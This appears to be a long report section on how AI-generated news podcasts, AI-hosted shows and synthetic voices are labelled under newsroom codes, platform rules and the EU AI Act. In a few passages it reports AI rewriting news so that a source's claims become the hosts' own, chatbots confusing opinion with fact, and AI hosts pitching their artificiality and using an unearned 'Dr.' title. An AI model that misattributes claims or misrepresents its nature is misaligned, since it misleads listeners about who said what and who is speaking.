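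The podcast seems to have continued after the criticism. *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) described it in June as available in the app. However, the article refers to the Post's help page and Digiday's launch report, so it is weak evidence of how well the podcast was working by then.

### Why rewriting is riskier than reading

Suppose an article says: "The senator said the plan would bankrupt small farms. Two economists disagreed." A synthetic voice reading this might mispronounce a word, but it would still attribute the claim to the senator and include the disagreement. To turn the article into a conversation, a model has to shorten it and give each host something to say. One host might ask, "So this plan could bankrupt small farms?" and the other might reply, "That's the big worry." This exchange leaves out the senator and the economists, so the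 hosts seem to be making her argument themselves.

This resembles the error that Post staff described, and it is easier to make in audio. In print, quotation marks show where a source's words begin and end. In the podcast, the same two voices deliver the facts, the quotations and the chat, so listeners depend on phrases such as "she said" to recognize a quotation. Those phrases are tempting to cut when a story has to fit into less than two minutes.

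Mistakes in a rewritten script are also harder to detect than mistakes in a verbatim reading, where any difference from the article is an error. Nearly every sentence in a rewrite differs from the article, so checking it requires judging whether the meaning has changed. The Post used a second model for this check, and that model can make the same kinds of mistake as the first.

BBC research on chatbots found similar problems when AI reworked news. The broadcaster gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its journalism, and about half of their responses had issues. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, said in Borchardt (2025), *Q&A with Peter Archer*, that the assistants made factual errors, left out context and confused opinion with fact. The study dates from early 2025 and covered text responses, so its error rate does not apply to podcasts made with current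 models. However, Post staff complained about the same confusion of opinion with fact later that year.

### What a label leaves out

A notice such as "made using AI" tells listeners how a programme was made, but not whether a journalist has checked the words, which they may also want to know.

The BBC used much the same method as the Post for *My Club Daily*, a four-week pilot of football news. ChatGPT turned BBC articles about five clubs into draft scripts, and a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs read them. Unlike the Post, the BBC had editorial staff check each script and recording before publication, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. This was practical because everyone following a club received the same update. The Post makes episodes for individual users, too many for journalists to listen to each one first.

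| | Who writes the script | Who checks the words before release | What the audience is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bulletin's audio articles | The article's author | Editors, when they edit the article | The voice is automated |
| The BBC's *My Club Daily* | ChatGPT, from BBC articles | BBC editorial staff | The summary was made using AI |
| The Post's *Your Personal Podcast* | A language model, from Post articles | A second language model | It is a beta, and listeners should verify information |

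The Post's notice is candid in that it alone, of the three, warns about accuracy, but "verify information" could be sensible advice about any news report. A more informative notice would read, "AI wrote this summary from our articles, and no journalist has checked it." Few editors would be happy to run that notice, which is a good reason to doubt whether they should release the podcast.

Poynter, an American journalism institute, does make this distinction in its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025). The template commits journalists to trying to verify AI material, but notes that newsrooms may publish some of it, such as chatbot answers, without prior review. It promises safeguards and regular monitoring in those cases. Readers of the policy can therefore learn that some material is unchecked, but they would still need a notice on the item itself to know which.

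Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code of IPSO, a British press regulator, covers everything its member newspapers publish, regardless of the tools used. The code includes a clause on accuracy. On that principle, a label disclosing the use of AI would not excuse a member newspaper for an error such as an invented quotation.

### Rules at the BBC, CBC and NPR

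News organisations have to decide on their own AI rules, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). The trade site IBC reports that the BBC's guidance requires any use of AI in its content to be "transparent and clear to the audience", and suggests that explaining how and why AI was used may help. In practice, the BBC labels AI where people might otherwise be materially misled. Archer told Borchardt that this covers anything an audience could mistake for real, and that the test is stricter for news. In news, the BBC also discloses AI that significantly affected how it made an item, such as AI used to translate an article.

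Archer said the BBC's internal guidance was also against using generative AI directly to create news, current affairs or factual content, though it allowed summaries and reformatting. *My Club Daily* fits this exception because it reworked stories that journalists had already written.

The BBC already uses synthetic voices for local forecasts in its weather app, though Rhodri Talfan Davies, the executive responsible for the football pilot, said it had no plans to use them routinely. It also allowed a recreated voice in the BBC2 documentary *The Jennings vs Alzheimer's*. *Broadcast* reports that the voice was that of Carol Jennings, who had lost the ability to speak because of the disease. Viewers could easily mistake such a voice for an old recording, so by Archer's test it needs a clear label.

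CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, promised "no surprises" in a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had drawn up a framework for synthetic media. Under this principle, audiences must know about AI-generated content before they listen to it. A notice under the play button can meet this standard, but end credits come too late.

CBC published further guidelines in November 2025. World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025) summarises their central rule as "Human oversight is mandatory: AI is a tool, never the creator." CBC journalists and their managers remain responsible for checking facts and making the final editorial judgment. A podcast like the Post's would probably break this rule however clearly CBC labelled it, unless "oversight" could mean supervising the whole system instead of reading each script.

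NPR, the American public radio network, has been slower to adopt AI. Its public editor, Kelly McBride, called its approach "cautious and deliberate" in November 2026 (McBride (2026), in *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*). Listeners would learn more from a specific rule about synthetic voices than from this description of the network's attitude.

### Apple News and Amazon

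Publishers on Apple News have to follow Apple's rules as well as their own. Apple asks them to label articles that AI generated or helped to generate, both in the byline and in a metadata tag. They do not have to mention AI that helped with research, headlines or editing if a journalist composed the article and vetted all the information. They must also clearly label AI audio that accompanies a story, following their own standards. If a synthetic voice reads an article that a journalist wrote, only the audio would therefore need an AI label.

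Apple has separate rules on accuracy. Publishers are responsible for everything they publish on Apple News, including material made by AI or supplied by another company, and Apple expects them to correct errors promptly and openly. A publisher that had labelled a faulty AI summary would therefore still have to correct it.

Publishers have less control when a technology company makes the audio. Amazon now offers Alexa Podcasts, which creates an episode within minutes on any topic a user asks about. Amazon named the Associated Press, Reuters and The Washington Post among the news partners of its Alexa+ assistant when it announced the feature. The Post can change or withdraw its own podcast, but if an Alexa episode misquotes someone from a Post article, the listener may blame the newspaper even though its journalists never saw the script.

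## Labelling rules on podcast and audiobook platforms

Apple and Spotify distribute podcasts that other people make, so their labelling rules can apply to producers who don't follow a newsroom's editorial code. One such producer, the start-up Inception Point AI, releases thousands of episodes a week with AI hosts. When its methods became widely known in September 2025, people in the podcast business called for compulsory labels. Apple had already required disclosure for about eighteen months, but many of Inception Point's shows didn't include it.

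### Inception Point AI

Jeanine Wright, who runs the company, was previously chief operating officer of the podcast studio Wondery. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* (2025) put the cost of an episode at about $1, which means a show can profit from advertising with as few as 20 listeners. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, the company uses AI models to search the internet for topics. One of its eight employees matches a topic with one of more than 120 AI "personalities", and the software produces the episode in about an hour. By late 2025 the company had released at least 175,000 episodes and counted 12 million downloads, an average of roughly 70 per episode. By mid-2026 it had more than 10,000 active shows, according to Quartz, and its network included *Pasta*, *Good Manners* and *Bad Manners*.

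The company's eight staff cannot check all of its audio. "There's no way we're listening to the overwhelming majority of our content," Jeanine Wright told Podcast Business Journal. Staff listen to new political and news shows before release, she said, and the company takes more care over health advice. For everything else, it uses several language models to check one another, much as The Washington Post does with its personalised podcast. A reporter for Indicator who listened to 19 episodes heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences.

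The company's disclosure has improved. In September 2025 Podnews picked out *Knitting*, hosted by Lila "Crafty" Walker, and found no mention of AI, although people reviewing the show had worked out that AI was involved. Soon afterwards the company was adding a sentence to its show descriptions: "This content was created in partnership and with the help of Artificial Intelligence AI." That wording plays down AI's role, since "with the help of" suggests that people did most of the work. By the time of TheWrap's article, the AI hosts were also disclosing at the start of episodes.

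Wright gave two reasons for the delay. She did not think anyone was considering AI disclosures when the company started, and she said it needed time to build a way to update so many episodes automatically. The first reason may be true of 2023, but it does not explain why *Knitting* had no disclosure in 2025.

The company's staff instruct its AI hosts to present being artificial as an advantage. Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* (2026) describes twenty wellness shows that the company released in under 75 minutes one April day, on subjects including panic attacks and gambling addiction. The host, either "Julia Cartwright" or "Dr. Mara Lennox", begins by explaining that an AI can discuss personal matters "without judgment, agenda or projection". Anyone who hears the beginning will know that the voice is synthetic, which CADA's listeners did not know about Thy. But the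 disclosure is also a sales pitch, and the title "Dr." suggests a qualification that nobody holds.

The practice was also inconsistent. Podnews found that the same company never disclosed the AI aloud in a Spanish series of biographies. Eight minutes into an episode about the writer Julio Cortázar, the audio includes repeated requests for clarification, in English, from an AI tool.

According to Wright, few listeners leave after the spoken disclosure, and sometimes the company cannot measure any drop. She concludes that people who like a host do not care that it is AI. This is the company's account of its own data, and it covers only whether people keep listening. Someone cooking may let a three-minute episode finish without trusting it, and people who dislike AI hosts may have read the description and never pressed play.

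### What the critics wanted

Podnews quoted the podcast producer Eric Nuzum calling the company's output "a steaming pile of hot garbage". His complaint was about quality, which a label would not improve. The advertising agency ADOPTER Media was concerned that advertisers, who often buy space across many podcasts at once through automated systems, may pay for spots on AI shows without knowing it. Its founder, Glenn Rubenstein, called such shows "a paper shredder for programmatic ad dollars" in the agency's *AI Disclosure In The Podcast Industry*. The agency wanted podcasters to declare what percentage of an episode was AI-generated. It also wanted a standard AI tag, like the existing one for explicit language, so that advertisers could avoid shows above a certain level of AI content.

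ADOPTER Media sells advertisements that hosts read aloud, so it has a commercial interest in human hosts. Its argument still holds for listeners, who also choose from long lists of shows and cannot try each one first.

Wright replied that nobody could draw the line. She asked whether a podcast is AI-generated if a person reads a ChatGPT script, if a synthetic voice reads a human-written script, or if a real interviewer talks to an artificial guest. She expects AI to become so common that producers will instead disclose when they have not used it, as photographers now mention using 35mm film. These are good questions, and platforms answer them differently. They are less of a problem for her own company, because a show like *Knitting*, with an AI script and an AI host, needs a label however they are answered.

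### Apple's two rules

Apple added its AI rules to its podcast guidelines in spring 2024, according to Podnews' *Podcasting comes to LA, with The Ambies live tonight*. Under the original rule 1.11, Apple required podcasters who used AI to generate "a material portion of the podcast's audio" to disclose this prominently in the audio and the metadata, which includes titles and descriptions. Apple did not define "material" or give a percentage.

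Apple replaced that wording between early March and June 2026. The rule now applies whenever AI produces any of the audio or video, and it lists synthetic voices, AI hosts and replicas of real people as examples. Podcasters must disclose this in the content and metadata of each episode and show, whereas the old text had "and/or".

Dropping the "material portion" wording matters most for documentaries. The cloned speech in *Roadrunner* makes up well under 1% of the film. If Neville had released the documentary as a podcast under the old rule, he could have argued that three lines were not a material portion, but he could not argue that now. ADOPTER Media's percentages would have the same weakness, because a few cloned sentences among genuine recordings can mislead listeners more than an hour of an obviously artificial host.

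Apple's new rule may also be too broad. Read literally, it applies to a human presenter who uses an AI-generated jingle. If that presenter and the producers of *Knitting* both write "made with AI", listeners cannot tell from the labels how the shows' use of AI differs. Apple does not prescribe any wording, so the presenter can specify that only the theme music is AI-generated, but producers can also use vague phrases such as "in partnership" with AI.

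Apple's Rule 1.12 prohibits podcasters from using AI "to mislead or deceptively portray real-life events", for example by fabricating news stories or manipulating clips to present a false narrative. Apple lists this rule separately from the duty to disclose, so labelling a fake news report would not necessarily make it acceptable. An openly imaginary conversation, like OFF Radio Kraków's interview with Szymborska, would probably be allowed, because the rule does not ban invention itself.

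### Spotify and YouTube

Spotify did not require AI labels on podcasts in March 2026, according to *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting*, a help page from the podcast hosting company RSS.com. Spotify prohibited deceptive content and could remove episodes that broke its rules. A synthetic host that did not imitate a real person could therefore present a show without any disclosure.

Spotify has since introduced two kinds of badge, but neither fills this gap. In May 2026 it extended its "Verified by Spotify" badge to podcasts. Spotify's *Building a More Trusted Podcast Experience for Creators and Listeners* lists three criteria: a consistent audience, a clean record under Spotify's rules, and listeners who are not bots. None of these concerns how a show is made, although Quartz described the badges as being for human creators. An AI-hosted show could meet all three, and a listener might mistake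 the green tick for a sign that the host is human, since in music the same badge does mean that the artist is a real person.

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put the second badge, "AI Persona", on profiles of artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. It introduced the badge because listeners disliked finding out that an apparently human artist was artificial. CADA's listeners might well have felt the same about Thy. The announcement covers only musicians, but the reason for the badge seems just as good for podcasts, and the label would suit Inception Point's hosts well.

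In May Spotify also repeated that it would remove podcasts that imitate another creator's voice without permission. This protects the person whose voice is copied, but listeners may still not know that a voice is cloned when its owner has agreed, as happened with the finance employee's voice in Sydney.

YouTube introduced a disclosure rule at about the same time as Apple. According to RSS.com's summary, creators must disclose realistic content that shows a real person saying or doing something they never did, depicts an event that did not happen, or could be mistaken for real footage. They do this by selecting an option at upload. YouTube may put a more prominent label in the player for subjects such as health, news and finance. Creators do not have to disclose using AI to help with scripts and outlines.

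This rule applies more clearly to voice clones than to ordinary synthetic narrators. Bourdain wrote "Are you happy?" in an email but never recorded it, so a clone reading the line shows him saying something he never said, and its maker would have to disclose the clone. A generic voice reading a history of tulips does not portray any real person or event, so it would need a label only if a narrator alone counts as something viewers would mistake for real, which is much less clear.

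### RSS.com's test and the self-cloned host

RSS.com, which hosts podcasts and distributes them to apps, added an AI tag in March 2026 and advised its customers to ask one question: "is AI doing the creative work your listeners came for?" Its *Guidelines for Labeling AI-Generated Content* gives examples, several of which would be answered differently under Apple's current rule.

| What the podcaster does | RSS.com's AI tag | Apple's current rule |
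|---|---|---|
| Has a synthetic voice narrate the episode | Required | Disclosure required |
| Writes a script and has a clone of their own voice read it | Not required | Disclosure required |
| Reads an AI-written script aloud | Required | No disclosure, since a person made the audio |
| Adds AI background music | Not required | Disclosure required, on a literal reading |
| Removes noise with AI | Not required | Probably none, since AI is only cleaning a recording |

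RSS.com is right to include scripts. A listener who follows a historian's podcast would want to know that a chatbot wrote the script, even if the historian reads it aloud. Apple's rule and the Australian radio code do not cover AI-written scripts.

The exemption for hosts who clone their own voices is harder to defend. RSS.com reasons that the ideas, words and editorial judgment are still the host's, so AI is "just the delivery method". This seems reasonable for a weekly bulletin of planning decisions, but less so when a host describes a parent's death, because listeners will hear a catch in the voice as grief when a model produced it. The clone that read Bourdain's email in *Roadrunner* had the same effect, although a living host, unlike Bourdain, can listen to the recording and reject it if it sounds false.

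Wright said that podcasters ask her privately whether she could recreate their voices so that they could take a holiday. Under the exemption, a host who wrote scripts in advance could do this for a month without using RSS.com's tag. Regular listeners might not mind, but many follow a podcast partly for the host's company and may feel that they are missing it. RSS.com lets hosts judge whether the synthetic voice matters, and hosts who want the convenience have a reason to decide that only the writing does.

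Advertisements read by cloned voices are another difficulty. ADOPTER Media argues that companies pay hosts to read advertisements because listeners trust the hosts' recommendations. Either a host or a clone can advertise a mattress the host has never tried, but the clone also gives the impression that the host took the trouble to record the advertisement.

Apple Podcasts now requires hosts who clone their own voices to disclose the clone in both the episode notes and the episode itself. Canadaland mentioned its clone of Jesse Brown's voice in the episode notes, which would meet only the first requirement. One sentence in the episode would meet the second.

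Nuzum told Podnews' *AI in podcasts* (2026) that RSS.com's website about disclosure was "asking all the right questions", but he doubted that a show needing the label would have much impact, because AI cannot be passionate. The consultant Steven Goldstein thought the real issue was whether producers intentionally misled their audience. Although intent is a fair test of a producer's honesty, it is a poor basis for labelling, because a well-meaning producer can also leave listeners with a false impression.

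### Audiobook narrators

Audiobooks have long credited their narrators, so publishers have an obvious place to disclose a synthetic voice. In December 2024 the Audio Publishers Association and its British counterpart issued guidelines on how to do so. Publishers send retailers details of each book in a standard format called ONIX. *Explaining AI narration* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidelines use separate ONIX codes for synthetic male, female and neutral voices, and another for a synthetic voice based on a real actor. Retailers are supposed to display the code as a credit such as "Narrated by: Amir (AI Voice)".

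Shoppers can see such a credit before paying, in the place where they already look for an actor's name. The code for a voice based on a real actor also shows whether an AI voice imitates a real person, which RSS.com's yes-or-no tag cannot. But the example credit leaves this out, so if "Amir" were a clone of a well-known narrator, a buyer would learn only that he was an AI voice.

The words in brackets matter because retailers give their synthetic voices human names. Apple Books launched AI narration in January 2023 with voices named Madison and Jackson for fiction and Helena and Mitchell for nonfiction. A buyer who saw only "Narrated by Madison" would reasonably assume that Madison was a human actor. CADA also gave its synthetic voice a human name, Thy.

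ACX, the exchange where authors hire narrators for Amazon's Audible, still requires a human narrator unless Amazon has authorised an exception. The main exceptions are Virtual Voice, which turns Kindle books into audiobooks, and Voice Replica, which clones the voice of a narrator who has agreed to it. In ACX's trial of replicas, narrators check the output for pronunciation and pacing, so they can correct the performance, but buyers still need to know that it is a replica.

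Spotify has tools that convert an author's ebook into a synthetic reading. It estimated in September 2026 that about one million audiobooks exist, compared with more than 40 million ebooks. A human narrator costs roughly $200 per finished hour, according to ACX, and editing costs about the same again. For many books, the choice is therefore between a synthetic narrator and no audiobook. This is a good argument for using synthetic narration, but it doesn't give publishers a reason to hide it.

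The guidelines suggest a label once AI has produced more than 10% of a voice. For a ten-hour book with one narrator, a publisher could generate almost an hour without reaching that threshold. This may be harmless if the hour is made up of scattered corrections to a novel, but in a memoir that the author narrates, it could include the whole chapter about a divorce. Apple's podcast rule now has no such threshold, so the same chapter released as a podcast episode would need a disclosure.

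### Following a tag to the listener's screen

RSS.com's upload form has a checkbox for AI content, such as an episode read by a synthetic voice. Alberto Betella, the company's co-founder, explains in *AI Disclosure in Podcasting* (2026) that RSS.com distinguishes between yes, no and not yet answered. If a podcaster skips the question, RSS.com adds no tag, so that it does not make a declaration on the podcaster's behalf. When an episode has no tag, however, a listener cannot tell whether the podcaster skipped the question, the episode predates the question, or the hosting company never asks.

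When a podcaster answers yes to RSS.com's disclosure question, RSS.com puts a label on the podcast's website and a tag in its RSS feed, the public file that apps read to find new episodes. Spreaker, the hosting company that distributes Inception Point's shows, had introduced a similar checkbox in late 2025. Spreaker displayed the answer on the podcast's page and in the episode description, but at first did not write it to the feed. It adopted RSS.com's tag a few days after the tag launched.

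An app must then read the tag and display it. Podnews' podcast pages do, according to its *Podcasts get AI visuals to help video transition* (2026). It is less certain that Apple's app does. Apple's *Content Requirements* list two sets of feed tags that every podcast must declare, and neither includes the AI tag. Apple could still read it, but RSS.com's assurance that its tag "handles the metadata side automatically" for Apple looks optimistic. Betella himself describes a standoff in which apps and hosting companies each wait for the other to adopt a tag first.

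YouTube can import new episodes from an RSS feed but, according to its *Deliver podcasts using an RSS feed*, does not automatically copy replacement audio files or later changes to the show's details. If a podcaster adds a disclosure after the import, the YouTube version will lack it until somebody edits that version by hand.

Someone who asks a smart speaker to play the latest episode will not see the tag, even if the app displays it, so the podcaster still needs a spoken disclosure.

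RSS.com evidently does not rely on the tag alone. In the Apple Podcasts description of an episode of its own show, *Podcasting Innovation*, it tells listeners that AI generated both the voice and the content, and that the episode may contain errors. Apps already display descriptions, so for now this text will probably reach more people than the tag. It is also more informative than Spreaker's standard label, "This episode includes AI-generated content", which Spreaker recommends for any use of AI, even in music or transitions. But software can act on a tag. If enough podcasters used it, an app could let people hide AI shows, and advertisers could exclude them, as ADOPTER Media wants.

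### Who checks the answers

Apple may label or remove a podcast that breaks its guidelines, and may suspend the producer's account. It appears not to have enforced its AI rule consistently. Within an hour of the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Inception Point had a new show about him online. *Podcast App Castro Blocks Inception Point AI Over Search Spam Concerns* describes a search for his name on Apple Podcasts that returned several of the company's shows. Only one mentioned AI in its description. Another was described as including "personal interviews" and the work of "expert researchers and journalists". The hosts may have disclosed the AI aloud, but Apple required disclosure in both the audio and the description, and a separate Apple rule requires accurate descriptions. TheWrap mistakenly reported that Apple did not require disclosure at all, which is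 understandable given the descriptions on the app.

Hosting companies have similar difficulties. Acast requires producers who use AI to generate a material portion of a podcast to disclose this in both the audio file and the description. It carries a show from The Daily News Now!, a network of more than 400 AI-generated local news podcasts. One episode, *New York Mandates AI Disclosure in Ads*, covers a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The only sign of AI in the show's description is the slogan "Every city. Every story. AI powered." A reader could take that to mean AI chooses the stories or helps the staff.

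Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke University, came across another of the network's shows while searching for a podcast by one of his students. He told Indicator that he was at first pleased to find a programme about his town, and only realised it was AI-generated when he heard the odd mix of stories. Indicator found that the show had repeated facts and phrases from the student newspaper minutes after they were published. Adair called this plagiarism, and clearly labelling the show as AI-generated would not have resolved that complaint.

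Smaller companies have acted more visibly. The app Castro blocked Inception Point's shows from its search results because it believed the company was flooding popular searches to deceive users. Listen Notes, a podcast database, removed 4,063 shows in August 2025, and 29,435 in the roughly nine months since the previous December, after deciding that AI had produced them entirely. Neither company acted because shows lacked a disclosure. An accurate label would not have prevented removal from Listen Notes, and might have made the shows easier for it to find.

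Some producers fear that disclosing their use of AI will count against them. John McDermott, whose company Caloroga Shark Media uses AI in production, told Podnews that he would gladly disclose anything but did not want to be "unnecessarily penalized" for it. His worry is reasonable, because Spotify by default leaves musicians with an AI Persona badge out of its recommendations, and RSS.com, according to Quartz, makes AI-heavy shows pass a human review before they can join its advertising marketplace. Sounds Profitable's *Industry on Generative AI Podcast Content* reports that RSS.com also requires a paid account and at least ten listeners in the past 30 days, though that is a low threshold for a company that needs only 20 listeners to make money.

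Some of these penalties are justified, because advertisers and listeners are entitled to avoid AI shows. But when producers label their own shows, penalties give them a reason to lie, since honest disclosure may lose them income that they would otherwise keep unless somebody noticed. Betella points out that podcasters have labelled their own explicit episodes in good faith for twenty years. However, anyone can hear swearing, and Müller and Choong's listening game showed that false answers about synthetic voices are much harder to catch.

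Software could do some of the checking. The Podcast Index, an open directory, uses AI to look for AI-generated shows among new podcasts. On one day in April 2026 it classed 45.7% of them as potentially AI-made and 44.6% as probably legitimate. These are the tool's own estimates, and it could misclassify a human podcaster with a flat voice and a formulaic script. An app that hid shows on this basis would need to let producers appeal.

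Spotify invites musicians to declare themselves for its AI Persona badge, but it also reviews profiles with larger audiences. Artists can appeal its decisions. Listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist or Spotify identified the profile as an AI persona, which gives artists a small reason to be honest. If Spotify extended the badge to podcasts, its reviewers might have to judge voices. They judge musicians by the name and pictures on their profiles, but a podcast host may have no photograph.

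## Legal duties to label synthetic voices in the EU, China, India and California

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required disclosure of some synthetic voices. National authorities can now fine producers who break the rules. Providers, the companies behind the software, must mark its output so that other software can recognise it. Deployers, such as a broadcaster using that software, must tell their audience about deep fakes. EU law defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that resembles something that exists, such as a person or an event, and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

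Article 50 is short, so producers have to look elsewhere for the detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, explain how the Commission interprets it. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues and published in June, sets out practical steps that providers and deployers can take to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission points out that the duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a company signs.

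### Who marks the voice and who announces it

If a Danish broadcaster uses ElevenLabs' software to clone a presenter's voice, ElevenLabs is the provider and must mark the recording. Bontcheva and colleagues generally ask for both signed metadata identifying the content as AI-generated or manipulated and a watermark in the sound itself, which is harder to separate from the recording. The broadcaster is the deployer, and it cannot count either mark as its disclosure because listeners must be able to see or hear the label without special tools.

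Providers do not have to mark routine editing, such as noise reduction. The European Commission also exempts assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into speech, including customised synthetic voices. But providers must mark realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use the AI system and how to use it. This is normally the company, not the individual editor or sound engineer. A firm that orders an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A film-maker who hires a cloning company, chooses the lines and directs the delivery, as Neville did for *Roadrunner*, is probably a deployer.

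A channel that only transmits somebody else's finished film is not a deployer, although the European Commission strongly encourages it to preserve the labels. Netflix's position could be less clear, because it now asks partners to get written approval before putting AI-generated material in a finished programme, and approving a voice clone might amount to sharing responsibility for it. The guidelines suggest that producers use contracts with distributors to make sure the audience still gets the label after delivery.

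Article 50 also applies to a deployer outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will hear the result, for example because the deployer authorises distribution there or posts a deep fake on the open internet. An American podcast company with listeners in Germany could therefore have to comply. The article does not apply if the recording reaches the EU through channels that the company could not foresee or control.

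The labelling rule in Article 50 does not apply to hobbyists whose use is purely personal and non-professional. Someone who clones a friend's voice for a joke on social media does not have to label it. A podcaster who regularly earns money from advertisements is acting professionally, however small the show.

### Dates and fines

Deployers have had to disclose deep fakes since August 2, 2026. Providers had until December 2 of that year to add marking and detection to generative systems that were already on the EU market before August 2. The guidelines limit this extra time to marking and detection, although the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, could give the impression that deployers had it too. A producer who cloned a voice with an older tool in September still had to tell the audience.

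Producers do not have to label deep fakes they generated before August 2, though the European Commission encourages them to. *Roadrunner* can therefore stay on European streaming services without a caption. For voices, the guidelines refer to the date of generation, but AI-written text published after August 2 needs a label even if the AI wrote it earlier. Read literally, the guidelines would allow a documentary released in 2027 to contain an unlabelled voice clone generated in July 2026. This could plausibly happen, since documentaries often take years to make. The Archival Producers Alliance's cue sheet, which records when a production generated each item, would be useful evidence of the date.

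The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A broadcaster with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a podcast studio with a turnover of €500,000 could pay at most €15,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

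Each EU country designates authorities to enforce the rules. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and listeners have the right to complain if they believe a station has hidden a cloned voice. Complaints matter because officials are unlikely to check thousands of podcasts for clones, but listeners have to suspect a clone before they can report it.

### When a voice is a deep fake

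The European Commission gives the example of AI-generated audio in which cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest discuss the news, which it classifies as a deep fake. It does not classify a voice cloned for a fictional character in an audiobook as a deep fake, as long as nobody is deceived about who the narrators are.

The condition about narrators could matter in practice. Suppose a publisher clones an actor's voice for a talking fox in a children's novel and credits the voice as AI. Listeners know that foxes do not talk and that the actor did not record the part. If the publisher instead credits the actor as the narrator, listeners will believe the actor performed the book, and the example no longer covers it. The example also does not cover a memoir, because the narrator is a real person.

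A replica of a dead person's voice, such as Bourdain's or Shackleton's, can also be a deep fake. The guidelines interpret "existing" to include people who could plausibly have existed, and they specifically mention replicas of dead actors. They also list inauthentic portrayals of people in documentaries among the uses likely to mislead an audience.

The test is whether the recording would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people the deployer could reasonably expect to hear it, given how and where they will hear it. The deployer's intentions do not decide this, so Neville's wish to honour Bourdain's irreverence would be no defence. If the likely audience includes children or older people who know little about AI, it may be enough that the clone would fool them.

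Under the guidelines, small edits such as adjusting volume or removing background noise can fall outside the definition, provided that the words and the way of speaking stay the same. Film-makers can therefore clean up an old tape of Bourdain, much as the Archival Producers Alliance allows.

### Does an unnamed narrator count?

A generic synthetic voice, such as the one that reads articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is a harder case because it does not imitate anyone in particular. Article 50 covers content that resembles "existing" persons, so an ordinary reader might conclude that such a voice is exempt.

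The European Commission interprets the word much more broadly. In its view, a simulated person need only resemble somebody who "can plausibly exist", and realistic AI personas count as persons. It adds that authenticity depends partly on how the content was made, including whether real people were involved, which is what listeners get wrong when they mistake a synthetic newsreader for a human. On this interpretation, a narrator realistic enough to pass for human is probably a deep fake, even if it has no name.

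One of the guidelines' video examples supports the broad view, although none of the audio examples settles the question. The video shows a "realistic synthetic influencer" trying out a sponsored product, and the guidelines treat it as a deep fake without suggesting that the influencer copies a real person. It would be odd to require a label for an invented woman on screen but not for an equally convincing one on the radio.

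A producer facing a fine could still reasonably argue that the Commission has read "existing" too broadly, and a court could agree. If the word includes everybody who might exist, it excludes little more than impossible beings such as dragons and flying humans. Under the guidelines, deployers also judge resemblance by comparing the deep fake with the person it simulates, but for an invented voice there is no such person.

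How the producer presents the voice will matter too. CADA promoted Thy as a real person, so listeners had good reason to believe she was one. Her voice was also cloned from an employee's, so her case fits the plain wording of the law more closely. The Bulletin puts the words "automated voice" under its player, which makes deception much less likely.

The safest approach for a producer is to disclose any synthetic voice that could pass for human. A one-sentence disclosure at the start costs less than a court case over the meaning of "existing."

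### Artistic works and documentaries

Article 50 has a lighter rule for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker still has to disclose them, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission says a feature film with a replica of a dead actor qualifies. A radio comedy that uses a clone of a politician's voice presumably would too.

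The lighter rule applies only if the work is "evidently" artistic or fictional, meaning that the people who encounter it could not be unsure of its nature. A realistic fake interview might therefore need the ordinary disclosure even if its producer considers it satire.

Documentaries are difficult to classify because they are both informative and creative. Under the guidelines, a documentary may be evidently creative or fictional in certain situations, but where a deep fake is informative as well as creative or fictional, "the informative character should always prevail". Most of the documentaries discussed so far would therefore fall under the ordinary rule if their makers had generated the clones after August 2. *Endurance*, for example, is a carefully made film, but people also watch it to learn what happened to Shackleton.

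People treat a voice in a documentary as evidence in a way that they do not in a drama, and the Commission is right to give that more weight than the loss of a seamless scene. Some directors will find this unfair, because a film is still art when it contains facts.

The two rules differ mostly in where the notice goes. For artistic works, Bontcheva and colleagues allow it to appear in the accompanying notes, next to the player, or on the entrance ticket at a cinema or exhibition. They also mention end credits, which is strange because the audience must get the disclosure no later than its first exposure to the deep fake.

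Under the ordinary rule, the code calls for a visual label as well as a spoken disclaimer when an audio deep fake comes with a screen, as in a television documentary. Read literally, this means a title card like the one in *The Andy Warhol Diaries* would not be enough without a spoken disclaimer. The code offers a standard "AI modified" icon, but over genuine footage it would have the same drawback as the frames that the Archival Producers Alliance suggests, so a caption reading "AI voice" would be better.

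### What the code requires for audio

When there is no screen, the code's main measure is a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning of the deep fake. The disclaimer should state the audio's artificial origin in plain language, either in the language of the programme or in English. "Where appropriate", it should also specify whether AI generated the audio or altered it. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to say what the AI changed, but do not require it.

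The English option means that a Polish station could warn its listeners in a language some of them do not understand. Signatories also agree to consider their audience's language skills, so a station serving older Polish listeners should use Polish, but requiring the warning to be in the programme's language would have been simpler.

For long or live programmes, signatories will, "where appropriate", add reminders at regular intervals while the deep fake continues, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. The reminders can be spoken or tones. The code does not specify an interval, and it is unclear whether "where appropriate" would let a producer omit reminders even after an advertising break.

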